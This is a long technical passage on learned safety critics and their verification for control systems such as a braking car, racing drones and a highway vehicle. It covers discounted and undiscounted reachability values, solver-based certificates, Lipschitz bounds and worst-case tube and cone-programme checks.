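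A worst-case guarantee holds only while the disturbances stay within the limit the designer assumed. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so if every disturbance counts as possible, hardly any state is safe. Suppose there is one noise source and the designer ignores anything beyond three standard deviations. At ten steps a second, independent noise exceeds that limit at least once in about 80 percent of one-minute runs. With a limit of five standard deviations, the chance falls to about 0.03 percent. A system that starts in a set that is safe against all noise within this wider limit therefore has at most about a 0.03 percent chance of failing in a minute, but the set is smaller.

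The second option is to compute the failure probability directly. For a fixed policy, the probability of failing within k steps is 1 if the current state is already a failure state. Otherwise, it is the average, over next states, of the probability of failing within k − 1 steps. The calculation ends after k rounds and needs no discount, but the critic needs the number of remaining steps as an input. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses the corresponding probability of reaching a target safely within k steps and derives proven lower bounds on it.

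A learned probability is hard to trust when the acceptable risk is small. If each round adds an error of 0.0001, the total error after 600 rounds can be 0.06, which is six times a risk limit of 1 percent. The probability also applies to a single starting state, so it differs from the share of starting states that fail, which the section on rockets, vehicles and drones covers. A machine that fails 1 percent of the time from every start has the same overall failure rate as one that always fails from 1 percent of starts and never from the rest, but a critic should assign very different probabilities to their states.

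Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, use a margin-based value in which positive means success, and fix it at M in the target and −M at a failure. They prove that if the exact value for a policy is positive, dividing it by M gives a lower bound on the policy's probability of reaching the target safely.

This bound depends on the size of the value, and the value's sign alone proves very little. If a machine reaches the target on the next step with probability 51 percent and otherwise crashes, the exact value with γ = 0.99 is about 0.02M, which proves only a 2 percent chance of success. Discounting loosens the bound further. A machine that is certain to arrive in 69 steps has a value of 0.5M, which proves only a 50 percent chance. The bound can prove a 99 percent chance only for states at most one step from the target.

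Pan and colleagues therefore divide the value by a learned estimate of the discount's effect on successful runs. This makes the value more realistic, but they state that it is no longer a certified bound. With 10 percent Gaussian noise on the actions, their method reached the target in 94 percent of runs with a simulated hopper and 80 percent with a half-cheetah. A version that gave credit only on arrival reached it in 32 percent of runs with the hopper and 44 percent with the half-cheetah.

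The expected margin is the easiest of the three to learn, but its sign is meaningful only if the margins measure actual harm. The car 30 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second stops with 5 metres to spare on a dry road, but needs 10 metres more than it has on a wet one. If the probability of a wet road is 30 percent, the average margin is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = +0.5 metres. Because the average is positive, the car would accept a 30 percent chance of hitting the wall. If the designer set the margin to −100 for any position beyond the wall, the same calculation would reject any probability of a wet road above about 5 percent.

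## Braking before a wall: what must hold at every state

A critic does not have to be accurate to give a guarantee. For a system without randomness, any function V, learned or not, is a certificate if two conditions hold at every state where V is non-negative:

1. The safety margin g(x) is non-negative.
2. Some available action leads to a next state where V is non-negative again.

Under these conditions, the states with a non-negative V form a control-invariant set that contains no failures. A controller that starts in this set and always takes an action that keeps V non-negative stays in the set, so it never fails. This proof uses only the sign of V.

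Both conditions follow from a one-sided version of the undiscounted safety equation:

V(x) ≤ min{ g(x), max over actions of V(next state) }.

If this inequality holds at every state, the margin and the best next value are both at least V(x), so they are non-negative whenever V(x) is. If each action is the one with the best next value, V never falls below its starting value and the margin never falls below V, so V(x) cannot exceed the true safety value.

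### Two guesses with the same training loss

Suppose the car approaching a wall has weaker brakes, which can slow it by at most 1 metre per second every second. The true safe set is then d ≥ v²/2, where d is the distance to the wall and v the speed.

Two imperfect candidates for V are d − 0.6v² and d − 0.4v². Both meet the first condition because they are negative once the car has passed the wall, but only d − 0.6v² meets the second. Under full braking, v² falls by 2 for every metre travelled. A candidate of the form d − cv² therefore loses 1 per metre as d shrinks and gains 2c as v² falls, a net change of 2c − 1. With c = 0.6, the value rises by 0.2 per metre, so the condition holds at every state. With c = 0.4, it falls by 0.2 per metre, so a braking car can leave the set.

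At d = 0.42 and v = 1, the second candidate gives +0.02, although the car needs 0.5 metres to stop. Under full braking, the candidate's value falls to zero after 10 centimetres, and the car later hits the wall at 0.4 metres per second.

The one-step condition holds at that starting state. With ten control steps a second, the car travels 9.5 centimetres in the first step, which leaves a value of +0.001. The condition fails one step later, when the value drops to −0.016. If a tester samples d and v evenly between 0 and 1, the candidate wrongly accepts 3.3 percent of the states, but only 0.9 percent violate the one-step condition. At a hundred steps a second, only about 0.1 percent violate it. Every wrongly accepted car reaches a violating state before it crashes, but a random test can easily miss all of these states.

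The two candidates are equally inaccurate, since each differs from the true value by 0.1v². Without a discount, their Bellman residuals also have the same size and opposite signs, so their squared training loss is identical. Only the error that makes V too high is dangerous. The cautious candidate makes the car brake 60 centimetres from the wall when 50 would be enough. An extremely cautious function that equals −1 everywhere passes the check but accepts no state.

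Values that are too low can make the check fail. Suppose V is exact except that it is negative for all speeds between 0.3 and 0.6. The car can stop from every accepted state, but a car going faster than 0.6 has to brake through those speeds and so leaves the accepted set. A failed check therefore does not prove that an accepted state is dangerous.

### Why the discounted solution fails at its boundary

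Suppose V(x) = 0 in the discounted safety equation and the present margin g(x) is positive. The best next value is then −(1−γ)g(x)/γ, which is negative, so even the best action takes the system out of the set where V is non-negative. The same happens wherever V(x) is positive but below (1−γ)g(x). On the trolley's track with γ = 0.99, it happens as the trolley goes from 69 to 68 steps before the crash.

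Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) make the same point about sets in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. The discounted solution classifies more states as safe than the true safe set contains. Because the true safe set is the largest set that can meet the conditions, the discounted solution's set cannot meet them.

In continuous time, the equation differs from a proper certificate in how fast it lets the value fall near the boundary. In the version used in *Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026), the value V can fall at a rate of λ(g − V) even under the best control, where λ is the discount rate. At the boundary, V is zero but this rate is still λg. A control barrier function, a standard certificate in control theory, also allows the value to fall. However, under the definition in *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and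 colleagues, 2026), the permitted rate shrinks to zero as the value does, so the value can approach zero but not cross it. *Deep QP Safety Filter* reduces λ by a factor of 1,000 during training, which makes the permitted rate at the boundary much smaller but not zero.

### Replacing "some action" with the policy's action

The second condition guarantees that a good action exists, but the robot may not take it. To certify a particular policy π, an engineer has to check the stricter condition that at every state x where V is non-negative, the action π(x) leads to a state where V is also non-negative.

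Suppose the learned policy brakes at only 0.8 of full strength. At d = 0.6 and v = 1, the candidate d − 0.6v² is zero, so the state counts as safe, but this policy needs 0.625 metres to stop. The candidate is therefore a valid certificate for the car but not for this policy, which would have to brake at about 0.83 of full strength or more.

Yang and colleagues describe the two policy conditions as necessary and sufficient, but under their own definition of a safe region, the conditions are only sufficient. A set consisting of a single safe state meets the definition, but the policy usually moves the system out of that set at the next step.

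### Searching the whole domain for a violation

A satisfiability solver can sometimes prove that a condition holds at every state, which sampling cannot do. Given a formula, the solver either finds values that satisfy it or proves that none exist. If the formula describes a violation of the condition, a proof that no values satisfy it shows that the network has no violations in the region searched.

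In *Certified Approximate Reachability*, Solanki and colleagues use such a solver to bound a network's error. Their network takes a time t and a state x, and approximates the worst margin between t and a fixed end time T under the best control and the worst disturbance. The exact function satisfies

∂V/∂t + min{ 0, H } = 0, with V(T, x) = g(x),

where H is the rate at which the system's motion changes V when the controller tries to raise V and the disturbance tries to lower it. If the controller can keep V from falling, H is at least zero and extra time does no harm. Otherwise, more remaining time means a lower value.

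Training reduces the error in both equations on sampled points. Because one bad point can spoil the bound, the loss includes the largest error in each batch as well as the average. The solver then looks for a state in the chosen domain where the network differs from g at the end time by more than ε₁, or a time and state where the left side of the differential equation differs from zero by more than ε₂. If it finds one, training resumes with a tenth of the samples near that counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the network's error at time t is at most

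ε₁ + ε₂(T − t).

The published experiment used a double integrator, which is the car without a wall. The task was to find all states the system could reach within one unit of time from a disc of starting states. The network had a layer that supplied squares of the inputs, followed by one hidden layer of 16 neurons with sine activations. Solanki and colleagues began with a total bound of 0.30 (0.015 for ε₁ plus 0.285 for ε₂) and lowered it by 10 percent after each success.

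| Total error bound | Training before the check | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 837 s | 1,367 s | Proved |
| 0.27 | – | 22 s | Counterexample |
| 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | Proved |
| 0.243 | – | 5,537 s | Proved |
| 0.2187 | – | 237 s | Counterexample |

Further training could not reach the last bound, so 0.243 was the final result. The solver ran for two and three-quarter hours in total, almost ten times as long as the recorded training. It found counterexamples quickly, but each proof had to cover the entire domain.

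The result proves that the system cannot reach any state with a network value above 0.243 within the time limit. The tightness of this bound depends on the size of the starting disc, which the paper gives inconsistently. The text sets the squared radius to 0.5, while a figure caption gives a radius of 0.25. Raising the value that defines the disc's boundary by 0.243 would enlarge the radius from 0.71 to 0.86 in the first case and from 0.25 to 0.55 in the second.

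### A false step in the proof, and a repair

The error bound is correct, but its published proof is not. The proof encloses the network between two auxiliary functions. The upper one adds ε₂ per unit of time to the margin, then takes the value at the worst moment along the trajectory. The enclosure is supposed to follow from a theorem in the paper, which states that this upper function solves the differential equation with ε₂ inserted in two places.

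A parked car is a counterexample to the theorem. Nothing moves, so waiting only adds to the upper function's total, which makes the present its worst moment and the function equal to g. A network with the value g + ε₂(T − t) passes the solver's check, because its residual is exactly ε₂, yet it lies above its supposed upper limit. The second half of the theorem's proof relies on the false assumption that the auxiliary function a moment later, plus ε₂ times the elapsed time, cannot exceed the present margin, as it does for the parked car.

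The network's error in this example is ε₂(T − t), which the final bound still allows. A direct argument proves the dangerous half of that bound in general:

- Let the controller always choose the action that best keeps the network's value from falling under the worst disturbance. The check limits the fall to ε₂ per unit of time, so by a later time s the value has dropped by at most ε₂(s − t).
- At any fixed state, the check also limits how fast the network's value can fall as time passes. At the end time it is at most ε₁ above the margin, so at time s it is at most ε₁ + ε₂(T − s) above it.
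- Together, these limits mean that the margin at time s is at least V(t, x) − ε₁ − ε₂(T − t).

The network therefore overstates the true value by at most the published bound. The argument also yields a controller that achieves the guaranteed margin if it can update its action continuously, the dynamics are exact, and the trajectory stays inside the domain that the solver searched. This guarantee does not cover a separately trained actor.

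This argument uses only one side of each check. The other side limits how far the network can understate the true value. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) proves a one-sided version directly. If the network's output never exceeds the present margin, and its residual is at most δ in the dangerous direction, the network overstates the true value by at most δ times the remaining time.

Solanki and colleagues used dReal, a solver that handles sines and other nonlinear functions by allowing small numerical deviations when it looks for a solution. A counterexample from dReal may therefore be spurious and cause some unnecessary training, but a proof that no violation exists holds for the exact formula. Still, no algorithm can decide all such formulas, and the difficulty grows with the size of the network, which is why the example has only 16 neurons.

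### A guarantee with an end time

The bound doesn't cover what happens after T. A car 1.9 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second needs 2 metres to stop. After one second of full braking it still has 0.4 metres left, so its exact one-second value is +0.4, even though it crashes about half a second later. A two-second horizon would include the crash.

As with rollouts, a lasting guarantee requires the system to reach a known safe set by the end time. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues reserve the term "backup policy" for a policy that brings the system into such a set and keeps it there. If the set is standstill, a horizon of v seconds gives the car enough time to stop.

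A time limit also stops small residuals from adding up indefinitely. In discrete time without a discount, suppose V exceeds the right side of the one-sided inequality by at most δ at every state. After N steps, the margin is at least V(x) − (N+1)δ. With δ = 0.001, the margin after 100 steps is at most about 0.1 below V(x), but over an unlimited time the inequality gives no useful bound unless δ is zero. The two sign conditions avoid this accumulation, but they must hold without exception near the boundary.

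### Training on the safe side of zero

Ordinary training does little to enforce a one-sided condition. Givens and colleagues tested DeepReach, a method that fits large networks to the same kind of differential equation, on four systems with 3 to 13 state variables. The networks violated the inequalities at 25 to 52 percent of sampled points, as expected from a loss that penalizes errors in both directions equally.

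ConDR replaces this loss with one that mainly pushes the residual to a distance ε on the safe side of zero, so that small fitting errors leave it on that side. It also defines the network's output as the margin minus a positive correction, so the output can never exceed the margin. Another term keeps the network's estimates from being needlessly conservative. When Givens and colleagues trained with only the one-sided term, the network satisfied every inequality but classified every state as unsafe.

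The full method violated the inequalities at 1 to 3 percent of sampled points. In a three-variable pursuit game between two aircraft, the network's value was at or below the true value at 96 percent of states, compared with 66 percent for DeepReach. From starting states that were safe under the exact solution, the collision rate against a simple pursuer fell from 4.6 percent to zero. In the six-variable version of the game, it fell only from 3.4 to 2.1 percent, so the remaining violations still mattered.

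The margin ε also allows for some modelling error. If an error in the dynamics changes H by no more than ε, a network whose residual is on the safe side by at least ε stays valid. In tests with a faster pursuer and a slower evader, collision rates stayed level until the change in speed reached roughly ε, then rose.

### What a sampled, discounted critic would need

Solanki and colleagues' method needs two things that a typical safety critic lacks. The first is a formula for the dynamics, which the solver needs to calculate H. A simulator that only returns the next state is not enough. The second is an equation whose solution is the quantity of interest. For a discounted critic, dividing the residual by 1 − γ would let the solver bound the distance to the discounted solution, but that bound would not include the error from discounting.

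One alternative avoids training. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) computes bounds on reach-avoid values, with or without a discount, and refines only the grid cells it cannot yet classify. But it is still a grid method, and it needs a model with a limit on how fast its output can change.

A critic can still be trained with a discount factor if the solver checks the two sign conditions instead of the equation. Training then only has to produce a good candidate. Yang and colleagues did this for nine simulated control tasks with two to six state variables. They trained each network with a discount factor of 0.9, which made its safe set too large. They then fixed the policy and searched for states that violated the conditions, using a fast gradient search first and the solver once the gradient search found no more.

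The value networks had two hidden layers of 32 units. Each unit passes on a positive input and replaces a negative one with zero, so the network is linear within any region where the same units are active. The solver has to consider up to 2⁶⁴ combinations of active and inactive units, although it can rule out most of them in groups. The final proof took from half a second for the double integrator to 312 seconds for a robot dog.

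The solver's first 14 calls produced no proof for the robot arm, even though the gradient search had found almost nothing left to correct. The robot dog's original critic, which came from earlier work without verification, had the same fault as the candidate d − 0.4v². It rated one starting state as safe, but its value changed sign on the way to a collision. The verified network classified the entire trajectory as unsafe.

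Correcting counterexamples tends to shrink the safe set, sometimes until nothing is left. Yang and colleagues counter this by adding states that are not failures and from which the policy enters the set in one step. For the car at d = 0.59 and v = 1, the cautious candidate is −0.01, but one step of full braking raises it to +0.009, so adding that state breaks neither condition. Even with such additions, the verified sets for the robot arm and for a pole balanced on a cart contained only about 40 percent of the states from which the policy could stay safe. For a pendulum, the share was 96 percent.

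Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, search for whole regions of violations instead of single points. They use decision trees to find boxes in the state space that probably contain violations, then draw training counterexamples from those boxes. In their runs, the verified share for the robot arm rose from 49 to 70 percent, and the average time fell from more than two hours to 29 minutes. For the cart and pole, whose violations have curved boundaries that boxes fit badly, the share was slightly lower than with the earlier method.

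### A proof about a model

These proofs apply to the dynamics in the solver's formula. For nonlinear tasks, Yang and colleagues replaced the dynamics with a fitted neural network and treat the fitted system as the one they verified. Clement and colleagues prove that a safety filter built on the certified set never lets the system leave that set, explicitly assuming that the fitted model matches the real dynamics exactly under the fallback policy. They suggest that a margin based on how fast V can change could cover small differences, but they did not verify one.

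They also tested a certificate on a one-tenth-scale racing car. In a physics simulator with a steering delay and disturbed sensing, the task controller collided in all five runs, the fallback policy alone in four, and the filtered controller in none. The proof does not explain this result, because the verified model had no delay and a free corridor of constant width, and the filter braked when the predicted state fell outside the certified set. The fallback policy probably collided because the corridor changed, since the certificate covers that policy only while the corridor stays the same.

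A critic that scores states and actions together needs a slightly different check. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) requires that wherever Q(x, u) is non-negative, the margin is also non-negative and some action at the next state has a non-negative Q. Maximizing Q over all actions at the next state would be difficult inside the solver, so a second network proposes an action. If the proposed action has a non-negative Q, the maximum is non-negative too. The filter can run without a model of the dynamics, but the proof still requires one.

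Li and colleagues verified such critics on four tasks with three to six inputs. An ordinary network's verified set was empty on every task. Another network multiplied the outputs of two parts, one that received only the state and one that received both the state and the action. Its verified sets had sizes from 0.47 to 0.69, which appear to be fractions of all state-action pairs.

These solvers still cannot handle larger systems. Givens and colleagues instead checked the residual of their 1,536-neuron network for a 13-variable quadrotor at 200,000 random points. With 99.9 percent confidence, the violation is below 0.158 on 99 percent of the sampled domain, but the theorem that turns a residual into a bound on the value requires that limit to hold on the whole domain.

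## Drone racing: a Lipschitz value function and worst-case certification

A learned system can have a guarantee without a proof about its critic. In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a critic and a policy for a drone race with 12 state variables, twice as many as the largest systems that the solvers in the previous section handled. Their proof did not use the critic. For a small ball of starting states, they simulated the policy once, stored its control inputs, and calculated how far the drone could stray from that run if it started anywhere in the ball and repeated the same inputs.

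In the race, the learned policy flies a small quadrotor, the chaser, which starts behind an opponent and tries to overtake it on the way to a gate with a radius of 0.3 metres. The state consists of both drones' positions and velocities in three dimensions. The model treats each drone as a point whose controller sets its acceleration directly. The chaser can accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared along each axis. The opponent flies straight for the gate, and the only disturbance is that its acceleration can differ from the prediction by up to 0.1 metres per second squared.

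The chaser reaches its target when it is ahead of the opponent, flying faster, and less than 30 centimetres from the gate's centre line both sideways and vertically. Until then, it has to stay inside a funnel that narrows towards the gate. It also has to avoid the air that the opponent's propellers push down, by keeping a horizontal distance of 45 centimetres at equal height and 63 centimetres when a metre lower.

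### A discounted value with an exact sign

The critic approximates a reach-avoid value that multiplies every margin at step t by γ^t, like the sign-preserving backup described earlier. With g as the safety margin and ℓ as the target margin (c and r in the paper), the score for arriving at step t is the lower of two numbers: γ^t times the target margin on arrival, and the lowest discounted safety margin up to then. The value V(x) is the best score that a policy can secure against the worst disturbances. It satisfies

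V(x) = min{ g(x), max[ ℓ(x), γV(x′) ] },

where x′ is the next state under the best action and the worst disturbance.

The exact value is positive on the reach-avoid set and nowhere else, for any γ between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, a trolley that arrives safely in j steps has a value of γ^j. But with γ = 0.95, the 2021 equation of Hsu and colleagues gives that trolley a negative value if j is 14 or more.

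The backup is also a contraction, so training does not have to raise γ towards 1 in stages. Li and colleagues estimate that this cuts training time to 1/N of what a method with N stages would need. Four of them had already proposed a Lipschitz continuous reach-avoid value with a contracting backup in *Infinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

The equation also implies that the system reaches the target from any state with a positive value. Suppose V(x) is positive but x is outside the target. The target margin ℓ(x) is then zero or negative, so the maximum in the equation must come from γV(x′), and V(x′) is at least V(x)/γ. The value therefore grows by a factor of at least 1/γ at every step until the system arrives. The value cannot exceed the safety margin, which is bounded, so it cannot grow forever and the system must reach the target. The safety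 margin stays positive throughout because it is never below the value.

The argument also limits the arrival time. If no margin exceeds 1 and γ = 0.95, a state with a value of 0.1 reaches the target within 44 steps, because after 45 steps of growth the value would be above 1. The argument uses only one direction of the equation, so a bounded function that never exceeds its own backup wherever it is positive would also prove arrival, much as the sign conditions in the braking example prove safety.

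The weakness is that states many steps from the target have tiny values, even when success is guaranteed. Li and colleagues illustrate their value function with a point on a line that moves from x to 1.01x + 0.01(u + d), where the action u lies between −1 and 1 and the disturbance d between −0.5 and 0.5. The point has to get below −1 without reaching −2. At x = 0.5, the strongest action toward the target holds the point in place against the worst disturbance, so the reach-avoid set runs from −2 to 0.5. From x = 0.4, the point takes 273 steps to reach the target under the worst disturbance. With γ = 0.95, the value at 0.4 is therefore less than a millionth.

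From 0.5 upwards, the point never arrives or fails, and its value is exactly 0. If the network's output exceeds its backup by 0.01 at all these states, their value settles at 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = 0.2, and they all become false successes.

### When the true value function is Lipschitz

A function's *Lipschitz constant* bounds how much its output can change per unit change of input. Suppose both margins have a constant of at most L and the dynamics have a constant of L_f, so one step can multiply the distance between two states by at most L_f. Li and colleagues prove that if γL_f is below 1, the true value function is Lipschitz with constant L.

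The proof compares trajectories from two nearby starting states under the same actions and disturbances. After t steps, the distance between the trajectories is at most L_f^t times the original distance, so their margins differ by at most L × L_f^t times the original distance. The discount multiplies this difference by γ^t. If γL_f is below 1, discounting shrinks differences faster than the dynamics can increase them, so the scores never differ by more than L times the original distance.

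For the point on the line, L_f is 1.01 and the condition holds for γ up to about 0.99. Without a discount, the value jumps from about +0.5 to −1.5 at x = 0.5, and networks fit such jumps badly.

For the drones, this calculation assumes control steps of 0.1 seconds, which *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) uses for the same race. In one step, a velocity error adds a tenth of its size to the position error, which gives a Lipschitz constant of about 1.051 if we ignore the opponent's steering. The condition then requires γ below 0.951, and Li and colleagues used 0.95.

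The choice of γ was also a compromise in practice. A small γ gave late arrivals values so close to zero that numerical errors removed them from the learned set, while a large γ could make the value function discontinuous and training unstable. The critic's loss fell faster with γ = 0.95 than with γ = 0.9999. A lower γ also led the policy to arrive sooner, because late arrivals score less than early ones.

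### What the theorem leaves open about the network

The theorem describes the exact value function, so it does not guarantee that the trained network is accurate or has the same Lipschitz constant. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) gives the usual argument that each layer of a network has a Lipschitz constant and that the product of these constants bounds the slope of the whole network. An ordinary critic is therefore Lipschitz, but its constant may be large. Five layers that each stretch distances by up to a factor of 4 allow a slope of up to 1,024, regardless of the slope of the function the critic is meant to approximate.

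Li and colleagues write that their algorithm often converges to a suboptimal solution with almost no training loss, and that the learned set is then unreliable. The algorithm trains the critic together with a control policy and an opposing disturbance policy. jamesjingqili explains in *Lipschitz Continuous Reachability Learning*, the guide to the published code, that the loss measures how well the critic matches the current policy, not how good that policy is. Because the two policies keep adapting to each other, the last version saved may not be the best. The only remedy the guide offers is to compare all the saved versions.

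*Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test that found false successes. The team retrained the method on a harder version of the race, in which the opponent's acceleration could be off by 2 metres per second squared instead of 0.1. They then ran the learned policy 4,000 times from each of 1,000 states under random disturbances. An exact worst-case value would be positive only where every run succeeds, but the critic gave positive values to some states where fewer than 99 percent of runs succeeded.

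In three training runs, it did so more often than a critic that Fontanari and colleagues trained to estimate the probability of success. Raising the threshold above 0.1 made the success-probability critic do so more often, but pushed false alarms above 6 percent. These results concern the critic's sign, not the certificates described below.

Errors also depend on how likely the states were to occur in training. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* compares a slice of the original race in which the chaser flies forwards at 0.7 metres per second with one in which it has no forward speed and is sinking at 0.5 metres per second. The learned value function was less accurate in the second slice, whose states are less likely to have occurred in training.

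### Capping the network's slope and checking a grid

An engineer can force a network to have a known Lipschitz constant, but calculating the exact constant of a given network is NP-hard even with two layers (*Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks*, 2026), so no efficient general method is known. According to *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), the common substitute is an upper bound, calculated by multiplying the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector.

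*Spectral normalisation* keeps this product small by rescaling each layer's weights during training. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) applies it to a robot's policy and estimates each norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weights. One round is accurate enough for training, but power iteration approaches the norm from below, so a proof needs an upper bound on the norms of the finished weights.

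In theory, the cap need not reduce what a network can represent. *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* proves that networks with every spectral norm capped at 1 can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on a bounded region. This guarantee holds only as network size grows without bound. Networks of practical size can approximate such functions poorly, because a unit bends the network's output by going flat for some inputs, and capped layers cannot restore the lost slope.

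*TAIL-Safe* (2026) describes a safety critic for robots that learn by imitation, with the critic's slope capped at 2.5. Performance dropped when the cap was below 2, because the network could no longer fit the data. The steepest slope found in 10,000 random tests was 2.31, which is consistent with the cap, but random tests cannot prove that the slope never exceeds it.

With a known Lipschitz constant, a check at one state also covers nearby states. Suppose F(x) must be non-negative everywhere, where F might be the amount by which the backup exceeds the critic's value. If F changes by at most K per unit of distance and is at least Kρ at some state, it is non-negative at every state within a distance ρ. Checking F on a grid can therefore prove the condition for the states between grid points as well.

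The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In a 12-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a grid with spacing 0.1 has 10¹² points. At a million points a second, the check would take almost 12 days. Even then, a state at the corner of a grid cell is 0.17 from the nearest point. With K = 2, F has to be at least 0.35 at the grid points, so the critic must stay that far below its backup. No target margin in the drone race exceeds 0.3, the distance from the gate's centre line to the edge of the corridor. Halving the spacing would halve the required 0.35 but multiply the number of points by 4,096.

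A program can check fewer points by refining the grid only where the result is still undecided. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) uses the Lipschitz constant to compute a lower bound on a network's output over a whole box of inputs, then tightens that bound step by step.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) combines capped networks with branch and bound, which splits a box only if the check on the whole box is inconclusive. The networks are used to prove that a controller can bring a system to rest. For a pendulum, the verified region covered 60 to 74 percent of the state space, depending on which of three designs enforced the network's cap. For a pole balanced on a cart, it covered about 5 percent with all three. Both systems are far smaller than the one in the drone race.

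### A tube around one simulated run

Li and colleagues need no Lipschitz constant for any network. Their first certificate uses the constants of the dynamics and the margins, which a designer can work out from the model. It takes four steps:

1. Simulate the learned policy from the centre of a ball of starting states, without disturbances, and store the control inputs.
2. Bound how far the real state can be from the simulated one at each step if the machine replays those inputs from anywhere in the ball.
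3. Subtract from each simulated margin the largest amount by which this distance could reduce it.
4. Accept the whole ball if the reduced target margin is positive at some step and the reduced safety margins are positive up to and including that step.

The bound in the second step follows from the Lipschitz constants. The existing distance grows by a factor of at most L_f per step, and a disturbance of size at most ε_d adds at most L_dε_d, where L_d is the dynamics' constant for disturbances. Starting from a ball of radius ε_x, the distance after t steps is at most

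L_f^t ε_x + L_dε_d (1 + L_f + … + L_f^(t−1)).

These distances form a tube around the simulated run. For the drones, Li and colleagues used a starting radius of 0.1, a disturbance of up to 0.1 and 15 steps. With the assumed step of 0.1 seconds, L_f is about 1.051 and L_d about 0.1. After 15 steps, the starting radius has grown to 0.21 and the disturbances have added 0.22, for a total of 0.43. The gate's radius is 0.3 metres, so even if the simulated chaser flies along the centre line, its reduced target margin is 0.3 − 0.43 = −0.13, and the check fails.

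Most of that width is an artefact of the method. The tube treats all 12 state variables alike, as if every disturbance pushed in the most harmful direction and every step stretched the error as much as possible. But the disturbance acts on the opponent and cannot push the chaser sideways, so the chaser's sideways error comes only from its starting position and velocity. After 1.5 seconds, that error is at most 0.1 × √(1 + 1.5²) ≈ 0.18 metres.

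| Steps replayed | Tube radius | Largest sideways error of the chaser in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 m |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.11 m |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.14 m |
| 15 | 0.43 | 0.18 m |

Under these assumptions, the tube can certify only runs that reach the target within ten steps. With a ball of this size, the lower bound cannot become tight even when the learned policy is optimal, because the tube is just as wide around the best possible run. The code guide incorrectly states that the bound does become tight in that case.

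### Searching for the worst case directly

The second certificate checks the worst case for each condition separately. Every trajectory that could result from the stored inputs satisfies a set of constraints: the start lies in the ball, each disturbance is within its limit, and each next state lies between a lower and an upper bound computed from the model. For each step and condition, a solver finds the trajectory within these constraints that comes closest to violating the condition. If that trajectory has a positive margin, so does every real one.

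The drone race has six target conditions (ahead, faster, and inside each of the corridor's four sides) and five safety conditions (four for the funnel and one for the airflow). The worst-case problems for these conditions are *second-order cone programmes*, optimisation problems with linear constraints and limits on the lengths of vectors. They are convex, so any locally worst trajectory a solver finds is also the worst overall. To keep them convex, the designer may have to replace the target with a smaller, flat-sided one and describe the safety conditions with suitable quadratic formulas. Both replacements must lie inside the originals, so they can reduce coverage without making the certification incorrect.

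The airflow condition needs an extra step because the required distance depends on the difference in height. The solver first finds the greatest height difference that could occur, then uses it to set the required distance for all trajectories. This overstates the danger slightly, since the greatest height difference and the smallest horizontal distance may never occur together.

The cone programme can take into account that the chaser's sideways error is at most 0.18 metres, so a simulated run passes the sideways test if it ends less than 0.12 metres from the centre line. The tube rejects every run of that length. The cone programme is slower to compute than the tube, but Li and colleagues could run either certificate ten times a second. The computing time grows only polynomially with the number of state variables and steps.

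That much computation certifies one ball, but to certify a whole region in advance, a program has to cover it with balls, and the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Covering the 12-dimensional unit cube takes at least 7 × 10¹¹ balls of radius 0.1, because each ball has so little volume.

Checking only the ball around the current state during flight avoids this problem. Unlike a rollout from a single state, this check also allows for measurement error, because the guarantee holds as long as the true state is within 0.1 of the measured one. A failed check does not settle whether the state is safe, because a different run, a longer run or a smaller ball might still pass.

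### Success rates in simulation

Li and colleagues compared their policy with other learned policies, starting each from the same three groups of states. The second task is a simulated highway with ten state variables, where a car must overtake another vehicle while a third approaches from the opposite direction. Each percentage is the share of starts from which a policy reached the target safely under random disturbances.

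| Starting states | Drones: new policy | Drones: two other policies | Highway: new policy | Highway: three other policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large bounded set | 76.6% | 57.2–72.9% | 87.8% | 55.5–75.1% |
| Positive critic value | 88.9% | 62.8–80.1% | 99.2% | 91.5–95.7% |
| Certified by cone programme | 100% | 96.7–99.5% | 100% | 88.5–94.5% |

The second row measures how often a positive critic value was wrong. For the drones, 11.1 percent of the starts with a positive value ended in failure, compared with 23.4 percent of all starts, so selecting starts by the critic's sign only roughly halved the failure rate. On the highway, it cut the rate from 12.2 to 0.8 percent. A positive value was therefore much more reliable on the highway, even though the method and γ were the same for both tasks.

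The certificate removed the remaining failures in both tasks. The other policies still failed from some certified starts, and on the highway all three did slightly worse from certified starts than from starts with a positive critic value. Certification means that a particular sequence of inputs works from that start, so the start may still be hard for other controllers.

The test was also easier than the worst case the claim covers, because its disturbances were random. If the opponent's controller does not correct for disturbances, a constant push of 0.1 metres per second squared moves the opponent 11 centimetres in 1.5 seconds, while pushes that change at random within the same limit typically move it about 2 centimetres. The 100 percent result is therefore a check against mistakes in the method or the code, and only the proof covers the worst case.

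### Stored inputs, a reacting policy

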